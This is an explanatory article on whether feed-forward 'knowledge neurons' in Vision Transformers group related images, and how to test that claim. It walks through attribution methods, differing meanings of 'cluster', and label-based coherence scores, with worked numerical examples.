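# Do knowledge neurons in a Vision Transformer group related images, and how can the claim be tested?

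## What knowledge neurons are and what the clustering claim says

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. It contains tens of thousands of hidden units, called neurons. In interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of trained networks do, a "knowledge neuron" is one whose activity contributes strongly to a particular output, such as the label "dog". Several research groups report that the images that activate a given knowledge neuron are related in meaning, and that classes people regard as related, such as dogs and cats, rely on the same neurons. However, published versions of this claim use the same words for different things, so anyone testing it must first separate these meanings.

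### Inside a Vision Transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the Transformer, by then the standard design for language models, to images with as few changes as they could. They split an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels on a side. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of d numbers (768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of their models). This vector is called a token and is the counterpart of a word. The network adds a learned position vector to every token, because nothing else would show where the patch was in the image. It also puts an extra class token, initially identical for every image, at the start of the sequence, and the final classifier uses only this token.

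The 197 tokens pass through a stack of blocks, 12 of them in ViT-Base. In each block, self-attention comes first: every token collects information from every other token, in proportions that the block computes afresh for each image. Then a feed-forward module, also known as a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token on its own. Both steps add their result to the token and leave the old content in place, so a token works like a running total. With LN for a normalisation step that comes before each part:

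z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

After the last block, the network multiplies the class token x_cls by a class matrix E, which has one row per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, p = softmax(E · x_cls). Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, treat each row of E as the prototype of its class, because a class scores highly when the class token points in a similar direction to its row.

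Feed-forward neurons process one token at a time, but attention has already mixed information between patches. Vilas and colleagues measured the effect in a ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches. They multiplied the final image tokens by E, as if each were the class token, and the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of them. When they switched off attention between image tokens, the figure dropped to 0.12%. So a neuron that fires on a patch of lawn may be responding to a dog elsewhere in the image.

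The neurons at issue are the hidden units of the feed-forward module. Based on the sizes given by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, ViT-Base has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 blocks, for a total of 36,864. ViT-Large has 98,304 in total and ViT-Huge has 163,840.

### A hidden unit as a key and a value

A feed-forward module consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

MLP(x) = GELU(x W_in) W_out

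Here x is one token, a row of d numbers. W_in maps it to m hidden units, where m is usually four times d, and W_out maps the result back to d numbers. GELU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The full formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also adds a constant after each matrix. The first shifts the point at which each unit starts to fire and the second adds the same vector to every token, so neither affects what follows.

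Call column i of W_in kᵢ, and row i of W_out vᵢ. Multiplying the matrices out gives

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where aᵢ = GELU(x · kᵢ)

The activation aᵢ is a single number that is large when the token points the same way as the neuron's key kᵢ, so the key acts as a pattern detector. The value vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the token when the pattern is present. For example, if the token is x = (2, 0, 1) and two neurons have keys k₁ = (1, 0, 1) and k₂ = (−1, 1, 0), the dot products are 3 and −2. GELU turns these into about 3.00 and −0.05, so the module adds about three times v₁ and almost none of v₂.

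This algebra is exact, but it also holds for a network with random weights, so it can't show whether any kᵢ picks out something a person would recognise, such as fur or wheels. That has to be tested by experiment.

The value also affects the output fairly directly. Because a token is a running total, a neuron that fires with strength aᵢ on the class token adds aᵢ(e_c · vᵢ) to the score of class c, where e_c is the row of E for that class. This is exact only if no later block reacts to the addition and the final normalisation is ignored. The approximation is much better near the end of the network than near the start.

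A neuron's key and value can represent different things, and they are harder to compare in a ViT than in a language model. A language model's inputs and outputs are both words, so researchers can describe key and value in one vocabulary, whereas a ViT takes in pixels and outputs class names. Vilas and colleagues give this as a reason why keys are harder to interpret in a ViT. They analysed the values and left the meaning of the keys to future work. The images that activate a neuron depend on its key and on everything the network did to the tokens before they reached it, while the classes it promotes depend on its value, so evidence about which classes a neuron promotes doesn't show which images activate it, or vice versa.

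### From language models to vision

The terms "key" and "value" come from work on text. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and found at least one for every neuron. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word, while more of those in the upper layers were topics, such as television shows.

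Geva and colleagues also turned each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word matched the actual next word in the neuron's strongest example. It almost never did in the lower ten layers. The match rate rose to 3.5% in higher layers, far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but more than 96% of the neurons still had no match on this strict test.

The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The average suggests that polysemantic neurons are common but doesn't establish it, because a neuron's patterns can be related. For example, one neuron in the sample responded to military texts and to texts ending in "base" or "bases", which arguably reflect one concept.

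Vision has similar cases. Nguyen, Dinh and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, show a filter that responds to elephants and to fishes, and another that responds to dogs and cats. Most people would call the elephant-and-fish filter polysemantic and the dog-and-cat filter a detector of pets. That judgement comes from the person's list of concepts, and the network had no part in it. (Their filters sit at the very first step, where the network turns patches into tokens, so they are not feed-forward neurons.)

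Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, using facts of the form (Ireland, capital, Dublin). For each fact, they gave the model several differently worded prompts with the answer missing. They scored every feed-forward neuron by its estimated contribution to the probability of the right answer, and kept the neurons that scored highly across most of the wordings. Setting these neurons to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, compared with only 1.47% for neurons with high activations, so the scoring method does find neurons that affect the answer.

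Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but they had adjusted their cut-off for each relation until the average fell between two and five. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how compactly networks store facts, though later authors sometimes repeat it as a discovery about this.

They also found that two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts about different relations. The idea that related image classes share neurons is the visual counterpart of this result.

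Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that such neurons exist but object to calling them knowledge neurons. They ran the same search on grammar instead of facts, and it worked just as well. The search identified one neuron in BERT in 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another in every pairing with "these" or "those". When they set that second neuron to zero, plural words became less probable and most singular words more probable.

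The neuron may reflect which words often occur with plural nouns rather than store the rule for plurals. The probability of "scattered" also fell, and that word doesn't depend on grammatical number, since "scattered rioting" is grammatical. It only occurs more often next to plural nouns. The interventions also seldom changed the model's answer. Across the reported paradigms, at most 5.2% of the choices between the right and the wrong form flipped.

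Niu and colleagues found similar brittleness in an editing method that changes the weights of the feed-forward module. After an edit, the language model GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" as if Ottawa were the capital. Someone who had learned a new fact would not do that. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward modules hold patterns of which words go together, and that these patterns should not be called knowledge.

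This objection to the word "knowledge" seems right on current evidence. It weakens the clustering claim less, because that claim only requires neurons to respond to patterns related in meaning. The "scattered" example is still a warning for vision, where a background can regularly appear with an object, as that word does with plurals. Vilas and colleagues removed the patches showing the object from their ViT's input. The correct class still ranked first for 38.68% of the remaining background patches, down from 56.24% with the object present. An apparent dog neuron could therefore be responding to lawns and leads. It is safest to use "knowledge neuron" only as a label for a unit with a high attribution score, meaning a high estimated contribution to one output, without assuming anything about what the unit stores.

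Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, extended the term "knowledge neurons" to ViTs. They looked in the feed-forward module because studies of language models had located memory there, and by analogy visual information might be stored there too. They applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to an ordinary ViT and to a network of the same size that had first learned to reconstruct masked images. The two networks had their knowledge neurons in nearly opposite layers. The location of these neurons in one ViT may therefore be a poor guide to their location in another, even when the architecture is the same.

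Research on models that process both images and text also uses the term "knowledge neurons". *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) checks whether suppressing the selected neurons removes the target knowledge and, separately, whether the neurons correspond to visual concepts. Separating these checks is good practice because a neuron can matter for an answer without matching any concept a person would name.

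### What "cluster" refers to

The vision claim is based largely on two short statements. Wang and colleagues write of "clusters of neurons that are most sensitive to image information". Vilas and colleagues write that value vectors "may promote and cluster semantically similar" concepts. The first statement is about groups of neurons and the second is about value vectors, although on a quick reading they seem to support each other.

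Wang and colleagues use "cluster" to mean a group of neurons with high attribution scores. These neurons need not respond to the same images, or even to similar ones. Such clusters exist in practically every network, because some neurons almost always score higher than others. They use the term in a passage arguing that identifying these clusters is not enough, because the clusters leave out how information travels from layer to layer. Later, Wang and colleagues also use "clustering" to mean that the same neurons tend to be selected for images of one class. This is much closer to the claim at issue, and it needs its own evidence.

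For Vilas and colleagues, a cluster is a group of classes. They multiplied the value vectors by the class matrix E and listed the classes that each vector promotes most. In their ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches, one vector's list contains racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. The grouping is computed from two weight matrices alone, without running any images through the network. It therefore shows which classes a neuron would promote if it fired, but not which images make it fire. Their cautious wording is justified because the claim rests on manual inspection. Some of the lists are mixed, such as one that contains guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster and catamaran.

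Nguyen and colleagues use "cluster" to mean a group of patches within a single picture. In the higher layers of a ViT, the tokens for patches that show a dog move closer together and farther from the tokens for a cat in the same picture. "Neuron" in their paper means one coordinate of a token, not a hidden unit of the feed-forward module. A reader who searches the literature for "neurons" and "clustering" in ViTs will therefore find neurons grouped by score, classes grouped by output weight and patches grouped by position in a vector space, and could mistake all three for evidence that neurons group images by meaning.

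### Coherence, distinctness and class overlap

The claim that neurons group related images combines three statements, each of which can be true or false separately. Coherence means that images that strongly activate the same neuron are similar in meaning. Distinctness means that different neurons respond to different concepts. Class overlap means that image classes with related meanings rely on more of the same neurons than unrelated classes do.

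A miniature network with four neurons and four concepts makes the difference visible. Suppose dog and cat are the only related pair.

| | Dog | Cat | Truck | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | high | high | low | low |
| Neuron 2 | high | low | low | low |
| Neuron 3 | low | low | high | low |
| Neuron 4 | low | low | low | high |

All three statements are true of this network. A row is coherent if everything marked "high" in it belongs together. Here, neuron 1 responds to pets, neuron 2 to dogs, and the other two to trucks and to cakes. Distinctness compares rows, and no two are the same. Class overlap compares columns, and only the dog and cat columns share a neuron (neuron 1).

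Small changes break one statement and spare another. Each line below describes a different miniature network by listing what its neurons respond to.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coherence | Distinctness | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | dog | dog | dog | holds | fails | fails |
| dog | cat | truck | cake | holds | holds | fails |
| dog, truck | cat, cake | dog, cake | cat, truck | fails | holds | fails |
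| dog, cat | dog, cat | dog, cat | dog, cat | holds | fails | holds |
| dog, cat, truck | dog, cat, cake | dog, cat, truck | dog, cat, cake | fails | fails | holds |

Four neurons that all fire only for dogs are perfectly coherent, so this network would get a perfect score in a study that measured only coherence, even though it can't distinguish a cat from a cake. In the bottom row of the table, dogs and cats share all four neurons while dogs and trucks share only two, so class overlap holds, but every neuron responds to both pets and something unrelated.

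The case with one neuron per class is a problem for the full claim because it separates the classes as cleanly as possible but leaves no overlap between them. Two classes, such as dog and cat, can share a neuron only if it responds to both, so the more exclusive each neuron is to one class, the less the classes can overlap. A real ViT also has enough neurons to give each class its own, since a single block of ViT-Base has 3,072 neurons and the usual ImageNet label set has 1,000 classes.

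The solution is to specify how broad a concept may be. The first miniature network meets every requirement because neuron 1 works at the level of pets and neuron 2 at the level of dogs. Real label sets raise the same problem. One value vector that Vilas and colleagues list promotes collie, border collie, kelpie, kuvasz and Eskimo dog. That neuron has five concepts if counted in ImageNet classes but one if counted in ordinary English. The level has to be fixed beforehand, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the results can usually make either distinctness or class overlap hold, and sometimes both.

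Coherence would be most clearly refuted if a typical neuron's top images were no more alike than images drawn at random from the same collection, or than the top images of a neuron in an untrained network. Polysemantic neurons complicate this test because they respond to unrelated concepts but can still score far above chance on average pairwise similarity. Suppose a neuron's 20 top images are 10 dogs and 10 trucks. Of the 190 pairs, 90 (47%) show two dogs or two trucks, while only about 0.1% of pairs would match among random images from 1,000 equally common classes. Two tight but unrelated groups among the top images count against coherence for that neuron, even if the average similarity is high.

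Distinctness fails if images from two different neurons' lists resemble each other as much as images from one neuron's list do, as in a network with four dog neurons. Checking neurons one at a time cannot reveal this failure.

The class-overlap claim fails if dogs and cats share no more neurons than dogs and trucks. The comparison with unrelated classes is essential because a hub neuron, which a method selects for most images regardless of class, adds to the overlap of every pair. Dai and colleagues give an example from language. When they selected neurons by high activation, two facts about the same relation shared 2.85 neurons on average, which looks like far more structure than the 1.23 from their attribution method. But facts about different relations then shared 1.92, so about two thirds of the overlap was also present between unrelated facts. A study that reports only the overlap between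 related classes can't show how much of it unrelated classes also have.

All of these refutations depend on the claim covering a definite set of neurons. "Some neurons in a ViT respond to related images" is nearly impossible to refute, because a search through 36,864 units will turn up a few that look coherent under almost any hypothesis. A testable version needs to specify which neurons it covers, what share of them should pass, and how broad a concept may be.

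## Choosing which neurons to test

A ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches produces about 7.3 million activations for a single photograph, one for each neuron at each token. Any test of the clustering claim examines a tiny fraction of these, so the tester has to decide which layers to sample, at which tokens to read the neurons, what rule to use for selecting neurons, and whether single neurons are the right thing to study. Each decision can push the result for or against the claim, so it is safest to make them before looking at any images.

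### Which layer and which token

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found that ViT features progress from abstract patterns in early layers to concrete objects in late ones. A study that samples only the last few layers is therefore more likely to find a neuron that responds to dogs than one that samples all of them.

Neurons in later layers may also be more polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scores the polysemanticity of channels, the counterpart of neurons in a convolutional network, in two neighbouring layers. The median channel in the deeper layer scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the shallower one. The shallower channels tended to respond to textures such as fur and stripes,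 and the deeper ones to objects or parts such as dog faces and car wheels. If ViTs behave similarly, the layers with the most recognisable concepts are also the ones where a neuron is most likely to respond to several.

Neurons in the last block affect the class scores directly, so a neuron there matters for "collie" if its value vector points towards the collie row of the class matrix E. If the rows for collie and border collie are similar, the two classes will share last-block neurons for that reason alone, and the overlap is weak evidence about the rest of the network. Sampling the same number of neurons from every block and reporting each block separately avoids mixing this effect with others.

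The choice of token gets less attention. Dai and colleagues read their neurons at the blank, where the language model predicts the answer. The nearest equivalent in a ViT is the class token. Wang and colleagues carried the method over to images, but their paper doesn't specify which token they used. This matters most in the last block. No attention step follows it, so neurons acting on the patch tokens there can't reach the class token, and their effect on the output is exactly zero. (Some ViTs classify from the average of the patch tokens, and for them this doesn't hold.)

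A tester who reads the patch tokens must also decide how to combine each neuron's 196 values into one. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 6 on two patches that show a bird and 0 elsewhere, while another has an activation of 0.1 on every patch. Their averages are 0.06 and 0.10, so averaging ranks the bird neuron lower, but taking the maximum ranks it far higher. Published studies use different methods. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, average over tokens, reasoning that many tokens carry similar information. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* describes a rule under which one strongly activated token is enough.

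Averaging a neuron's activation over patches suits concepts that fill the picture, such as sky or grass, and taking the maximum suits small objects. Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViTs keep spatial information in every layer except the last, so patch positions in that layer are a poor guide to location.

### Picking the most active neurons

The simplest selection rule is to run the image through the network once and keep the neuron with the largest activation in each block. Wang and colleagues use it as a baseline. It takes little compute, but it tends to select neurons that are active regardless of the image.

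Dai and colleagues compared neurons chosen by activation with neurons chosen by their attribution method in BERT. They collected texts that stated a fact, texts that mentioned only its subject, and random texts. Neurons chosen by activation had nearly the same average activation on all three kinds of text (2.47, 2.31 and 2.24). Neurons chosen by attribution were much less active, but they responded to the fact, with averages of 0.49, 0.02 and −0.02.

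In a ViT, neurons that are active for every image would become hub neurons and inflate the overlap between classes. Subtracting each neuron's average activation over a broad set of images before ranking the neurons should remove much of this problem.

A random sample of neurons ranked by activation is still arguably the fairest choice for testing coherence, because coherence doesn't involve the network's output and the sample shows what a typical neuron does. Activation is less suited to testing class overlap, because a strong activation doesn't show that the output relies on the neuron.

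### Knowledge attribution

Attribution methods try to measure that reliance. The one behind knowledge neurons is integrated gradients, which was designed to find out which parts of an input matter. It starts from an empty baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up how sensitive the output F is to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

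*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for example, applies it to a model that takes images and text as input, with a black image as the visual baseline.

Dai and colleagues applied the idea to a neuron in place of an input, with zero as the baseline. Wang and colleagues use the same formula for images:

Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂Fₓ(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's real activation on image x, and Fₓ(αw̄) is the probability of the correct class when the activation is set to αw̄. Wang and colleagues replace the integral with an average over 20 equally spaced values of α, then keep the five highest-scoring neurons for each image.

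When only one neuron changes, the integral adds up the small changes in F as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its original value w̄. The total is Fₓ(w̄) − Fₓ(0), the probability lost when the neuron is set to zero. Ablating the same neurons on the same images therefore largely repeats the selection step, so a drop in probability is expected.

It also means that the score misses neurons that can substitute for each other. For example, if a toy output is F = min(1, a + b) and both activations are 1, setting either neuron to zero leaves F at 1, so both get a score of 0, although setting both to zero reduces F to 0. Integrated gradients gives each neuron 0.5 when the two are scaled together, which is also each neuron's Shapley value. *Neural Response Interpretation Through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) defines the Shapley value as the average effect of removing a feature over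 all possible combinations of the others, and describes integrated gradients as a way to approximate it.

The difference matters in practice because the programs probably don't follow the formula literally. Dai and colleagues report that finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts takes 13.3 seconds. Scaling one neuron at a time would take 9 × 20 × 36,864 gradient calculations, about 6.6 million, which is not feasible in that time on their hardware. The code must therefore scale many neurons at once, which can give redundant neurons high scores where the printed formula would give them zero. A tester should state which version they ran.

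Keeping a fixed number of neurons also has a drawback. Dai and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least 0.2 times the maximum, then discarded those that didn't recur across different wordings of the fact. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe has neither step. It returns five neurons for every image, even when no neuron matters much or when fifty matter about equally. It can also select a neuron that reacts to the lighting in one photograph.

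Replacing the second step with a rule that keeps neurons recurring across photographs of the same class would build class-level agreement into the selection, so finding such agreement later would not be evidence for the claim. Keeping neurons that recur across crops, mirror images and altered backgrounds of one photograph would remove some accidental neurons without this problem. *NEAT* (2025) makes the related point, for language models, that importance for a single input doesn't identify the neurons that carry a concept across many inputs.

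Wang and colleagues used this procedure when they found the almost inverted layer distributions in two ViTs. Both networks are ViT-Base models with 16-pixel patches that end up as ImageNet classifiers, but their training differed. One learned from labelled images from the start, while the other, a masked autoencoder, first learned to reconstruct images and was then fine-tuned on labels.

Any claim about a ViT's knowledge neurons therefore has to specify both the trained network and the selection rule, because changing the rule alone can change which neurons are selected. *Two-stage Filtering* reports results for three selection methods on the image-captioning system MiniGPT-4. One selected neurons mostly in the early layers, another in the middle and later layers, and the third almost entirely in the last layer.

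Part of the inversion may come from the measurement. Wang and colleagues note that gradient-based scores are hard to compare fairly between layers at different depths. If gradients are larger in the early blocks of one network and the late blocks of another, the top five neurons will come from those blocks. Ranking neurons within each block would show whether the two networks differ in any other way. Wang and colleagues also compare only one network of each kind, so training several copies of each from different random starting points would show how much of the inversion is due to the type of training.

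### A path through the layers

Wang and colleagues took the inversion as a reason to change the method. They argue that information passes through every layer on its way to the output, so every layer should contain at least one significant neuron. Their method looks for a path with one neuron per block and scores all the neurons on it together. The Joint Attribution Score of neurons w₁ to w_N is

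JAS = Σₙ w̄ₙ × ∫₀¹ Σₗ ∂Fₓ(αw̄₁, …, αw̄_N)/∂wₗ dα

with n and l both running from 1 to N. All the neurons on the path rise from zero to their real activations at the same time.

A ViT-Base has 3,072¹² possible paths with one neuron per block, more than 10⁴¹, so the search builds a path block by block instead of testing them all. It scores every neuron in the first block and keeps the best, then scores each neuron in the second block together with the one already chosen, keeps the best pair, and continues to the last block. This tests 36,864 candidates per image. In the first block, the score is the same as knowledge attribution because the path has only one neuron. The search never revisits a choice, so it can miss a better path that starts with a weaker neuron.

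The result has one neuron in every block by construction. It can't show where knowledge neurons are concentrated, and it doesn't explain the inversion.

Wang and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set for four networks. They report these mean scores for the most active neurons and for the neurons that the search selected:

| Network | Blocks | Neurons per block | Most active neurons | Path search |
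|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 3,072 | −0.0034 | 0.4078 |
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 3,072 | 0.0288 | 0.6610 |
| ViT-L/32 | 24 | 4,096 | −0.0065 | 1.0086 |
| Masked autoencoder B/16 | 12 | 3,072 | 0.0013 | 0.0095 |

The path search scores highest in every comparison, but it chose its neurons to maximise this score, and Wang and colleagues say they expected this result. The near-zero scores of the most active neurons are more informative, because they agree with what Dai and colleagues found in BERT.

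The printed formula has a problem because its double sum multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradients of all the neurons on the path, whereas ordinary integrated gradients use only that neuron's own gradient. For example (this check is not in the paper), if the output is F = a + 3b, with activations a = 1 and b = 2, turning both neurons off lowers F from 7 to 0. The gradients are 1 and 3 everywhere, so ordinary integrated gradients give 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, the true change in F. The printed formula gives 1 × (1 + 3) + 2 × (1 + 3) = 12.

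The extra terms can change which neuron the search selects. Suppose the path already contains a neuron with activation 1 and gradient 1, and the next block has two candidates. Candidate c has activation 10 and gradient 0, so it has no effect on the output. Candidate d has activation 1 and gradient 3. Ordinary integrated gradients score the path at 1 with c and 4 with d. The printed formula gives (1 + 10) × (1 + 0) = 11 with c and (1 + 1) × (1 + 3) = 8 with d, so the search would select c. A neuron that is strongly active on every image could enter many paths this way and become a hub.

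The formula may be a misprint, but two of the published mean scores suggest it isn't. The output F is a probability, so it can't change by more than 1, yet the mean score for ViT-L/32 is 1.0086. In the masked autoencoder, the mean score is only 0.0095, although setting the path's neurons to zero cut accuracy by 26.50 percentage points. The ordinary score would equal the average loss of probability from that intervention, and a loss below one percentage point is hard to reconcile with such a drop in accuracy. Approximating the integral with 20 steps adds some error, but probably not this much.

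Wang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone can settle the question by running the two-neuron example through it. The answer affects both the score and their finding that similar classes use similar neurons, which is based on the paths this search selected.

*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) describes another method for linking neurons across layers, which connects two neurons when one depends on the other and they are semantically aligned. This may be a sensible way to trace a concept through a network, but neurons selected because their meanings match can't then serve as evidence that a ViT groups neurons by meaning.

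### Erasing the object

A tester can also change the image and see which neurons react. *Two-stage Filtering* does this with MiniGPT-4, which passes the output of a ViT to the language model Llama-2. It selects neurons in the language model, at the positions that hold the image, so its results don't describe neurons inside a ViT, but the same procedure would also work on a ViT.

The first stage starts with a photograph of an object, such as a bear, and uses inpainting software to replace the bear with matching background. The model processes both versions, and the method keeps every neuron whose activation at one or more image positions is higher on the original than on the edited version by more than a set threshold. In the second stage, the model completes the caption "The image shows a". The method multiplies each remaining neuron's activation by the gradient of the score for "bear" and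 keeps the neuron if the product exceeds a second threshold. This removes neurons that respond to the bear but contribute little to naming it.

Erasing the object is useful for testing the clustering claim mainly because it leaves the background in place. A neuron that fires on riverbanks will fire on both the original and the edited image, so it won't be selected, whereas knowledge attribution would keep it if the riverbank helped the model recognise the bear. To test the selected neurons, the study added random noise to them and checked the captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the object disappeared from the captions at a rate of 0.77, and other objects survived at a rate of 0.70. A rival gradient-based method removed the object almost as often (0.75) but preserved other objects much less often (0.37).

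This evidence comes from only 90 photographs of 30 kinds of object. The researchers set the activation threshold by hand, from 0.8 for an umbrella to 2.5 for a banana, so other researchers might have selected different neurons. They could use only photographs where the caption named the object before the erasure but not after. That rule excludes cases where the model infers the object from its surroundings, which is where background neurons would matter most.

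Inpainting also changes texture, so a neuron that responds to sharp edges may become less active because the painted area is smooth. Erasing a background patch of the same size would test for this, since a neuron that reacts equally to that edit isn't responding to the bear.

### One neuron or a learned feature

All of these rules assume that the neuron is the right unit. Kim and colleagues state that neurons in ViTs are more polysemantic than those in convolutional networks, but they cite earlier work for this and don't measure it themselves. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports, based on inspecting examples by eye, that a ViT tended to need more units per visual concept than a convolutional network did. This doesn't show that each neuron responds to more concepts, since a hundred neurons could all respond only to bird heads and each would be monosemantic.

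Polysemantic units exist in both designs. *PURE* (2024) splits the images for each of 2,048 neurons in a convolutional network into two groups. For a few hundred neurons, the groups were much more uniform than the original set. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports, in pictures and in text, and another that responds to doughnuts and carrots.

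*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two reasons why a single neuron may respond to unrelated concepts. A network may have more concepts to represent than units, or it may represent a concept with a combination of units rather than a single unit. Either would be enough to make single neurons look incoherent, even in a network that groups related images.

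The division into neurons is also partly arbitrary. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) lists implementation invariance among the properties of integrated gradients, which means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions for their inputs. This guarantee doesn't extend to hidden neurons. If we replaced a neuron with two copies, each with its output weights halved, the network's output would not change, but each copy would get roughly half the score and might fall out of the top five.

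The main alternative is to learn new units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kim and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three ViTs and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. To compare how well small sets of features and neurons account for the network's output, they kept only the selected units, fixed the rest at their median activation and measured how much of the class score remained. In the supervised ViT, 94.1% remained with features and 61.4% with neurons, averaged over sets of different sizes. With randomly chosen sets, 30.2% remained for features and 24.9% for neurons.

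That is a large gap, but it may not apply to knowledge neurons. Kim and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the tokens as they pass between blocks, so their "neurons" appear to be the coordinates of a token. Nothing in the architecture gives a single coordinate a special role, whereas each hidden unit of the feed-forward module passes through its own nonlinearity. The 2025 paper *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reaches that conclusion about these hidden units in language models, which suggests that learned features could have a much smaller advantage over them.

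Transcoders are a closer match to the feed-forward neurons. They learn to reproduce the module's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) trained a version whose features can also write to later blocks, and found that these features matter to the output. Replacing ten important features of a class with their average activations lowered the accuracy of a supervised ViT from 0.70 to 0.44, while replacing ten random features lowered it to 0.66.

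Chen and colleagues found that using more features, and having more of them active at once, imitated the network better but made the features less monosemantic. They compromised on 6,144 features and a sparsity of 35. Kim and colleagues note that there are no agreed settings for ViTs. This complicates a clustering test, because if researchers tune features partly for monosemanticity, a high monosemanticity score afterwards partly reflects that tuning. Sparsity may also favour features that fire on a few similar images even where the network has learned nothing, so learned features need an untrained control at least as much as neurons do.

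The published claim is about neurons, so they are the right place to start. The most useful design runs the same tests on a random sample of neurons from each block, the neurons that an attribution rule selects, and learned features from the same blocks. If only the attribution-selected neurons pass, the claim holds for that minority of neurons. If only the learned features pass, the network may still group related images, but its individual neurons don't.

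## Scoring how alike a neuron's images are

A coherence test starts with a record of how strongly each chosen neuron responded to every image in a collection. It turns that record into a score that is high when the images that drew strong responses are related. Older scores rely on the images' labels, while newer ones use a second network to measure how similar two images are. Either kind can give a coherent neuron a poor score, so it helps to work through the arithmetic on small examples first.

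### Scores that use labels

The class selectivity index measures how much a neuron favours a single class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a study of convolutional networks, computes it from the neuron's average activation on the images of each class. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the average for the remaining classes, then

index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

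The index is 0 for a neuron that is equally active for all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class. If a neuron's average activation is 4 on collies and 1 on everything else, its index is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6.

The index ignores whether the classes a neuron responds to have anything in common. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on both collies and fire engines, and 0 on the other 998 ImageNet classes. Then μ_rest is 4/999 and the index is 0.998. A neuron with the same averages, but for collies and border collies, gets the same score. A neuron that averages 4 on each of the roughly 400 animal classes and 0 on the rest scores only 0.43, although "animals" is a reasonable concept. *Selectivity considered harmful* acknowledges this second problem, noting that a unit with some information about many classes would have a low index.

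The index is guaranteed to lie between 0 and 1 only if the class averages aren't negative, but GELU lets the activations of a ViT's feed-forward neurons fall to about −0.17. A neuron with μ_max = 0.05 and μ_rest = −0.10 would have an index of −3. Setting negative activations to zero before averaging avoids this.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) applies the index to the channels of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and averages each channel over all positions in the image. Averaging this way disadvantages neurons for small objects, as averaging over patch tokens does in a ViT.

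An older index, from *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017), uses the class labels of the N images that activate a neuron most, giving more weight to labels from images with higher activations. The index is 1 when a single class dominates and 0 when all N images count as different classes. The method also lists the classes the neuron favours. This list is more useful than the index for testing coherence, because a person can see whether "collie" appears next to "border collie" or next to "fire engine".

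All these scores are limited by the labels they use. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) scores units in ViTs against the classes of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It lists as a limitation that classes may be too coarse for features that cut across them, such as textures and parts. For example, a neuron that detects stripes would fire on both zebras and deckchairs, so it would score as incoherent. The paper's finding that topographic training doesn't improve monosemanticity is therefore about monosemanticity as measured by classes, and the paper suggests repeating the test with a score that doesn't need class labels.

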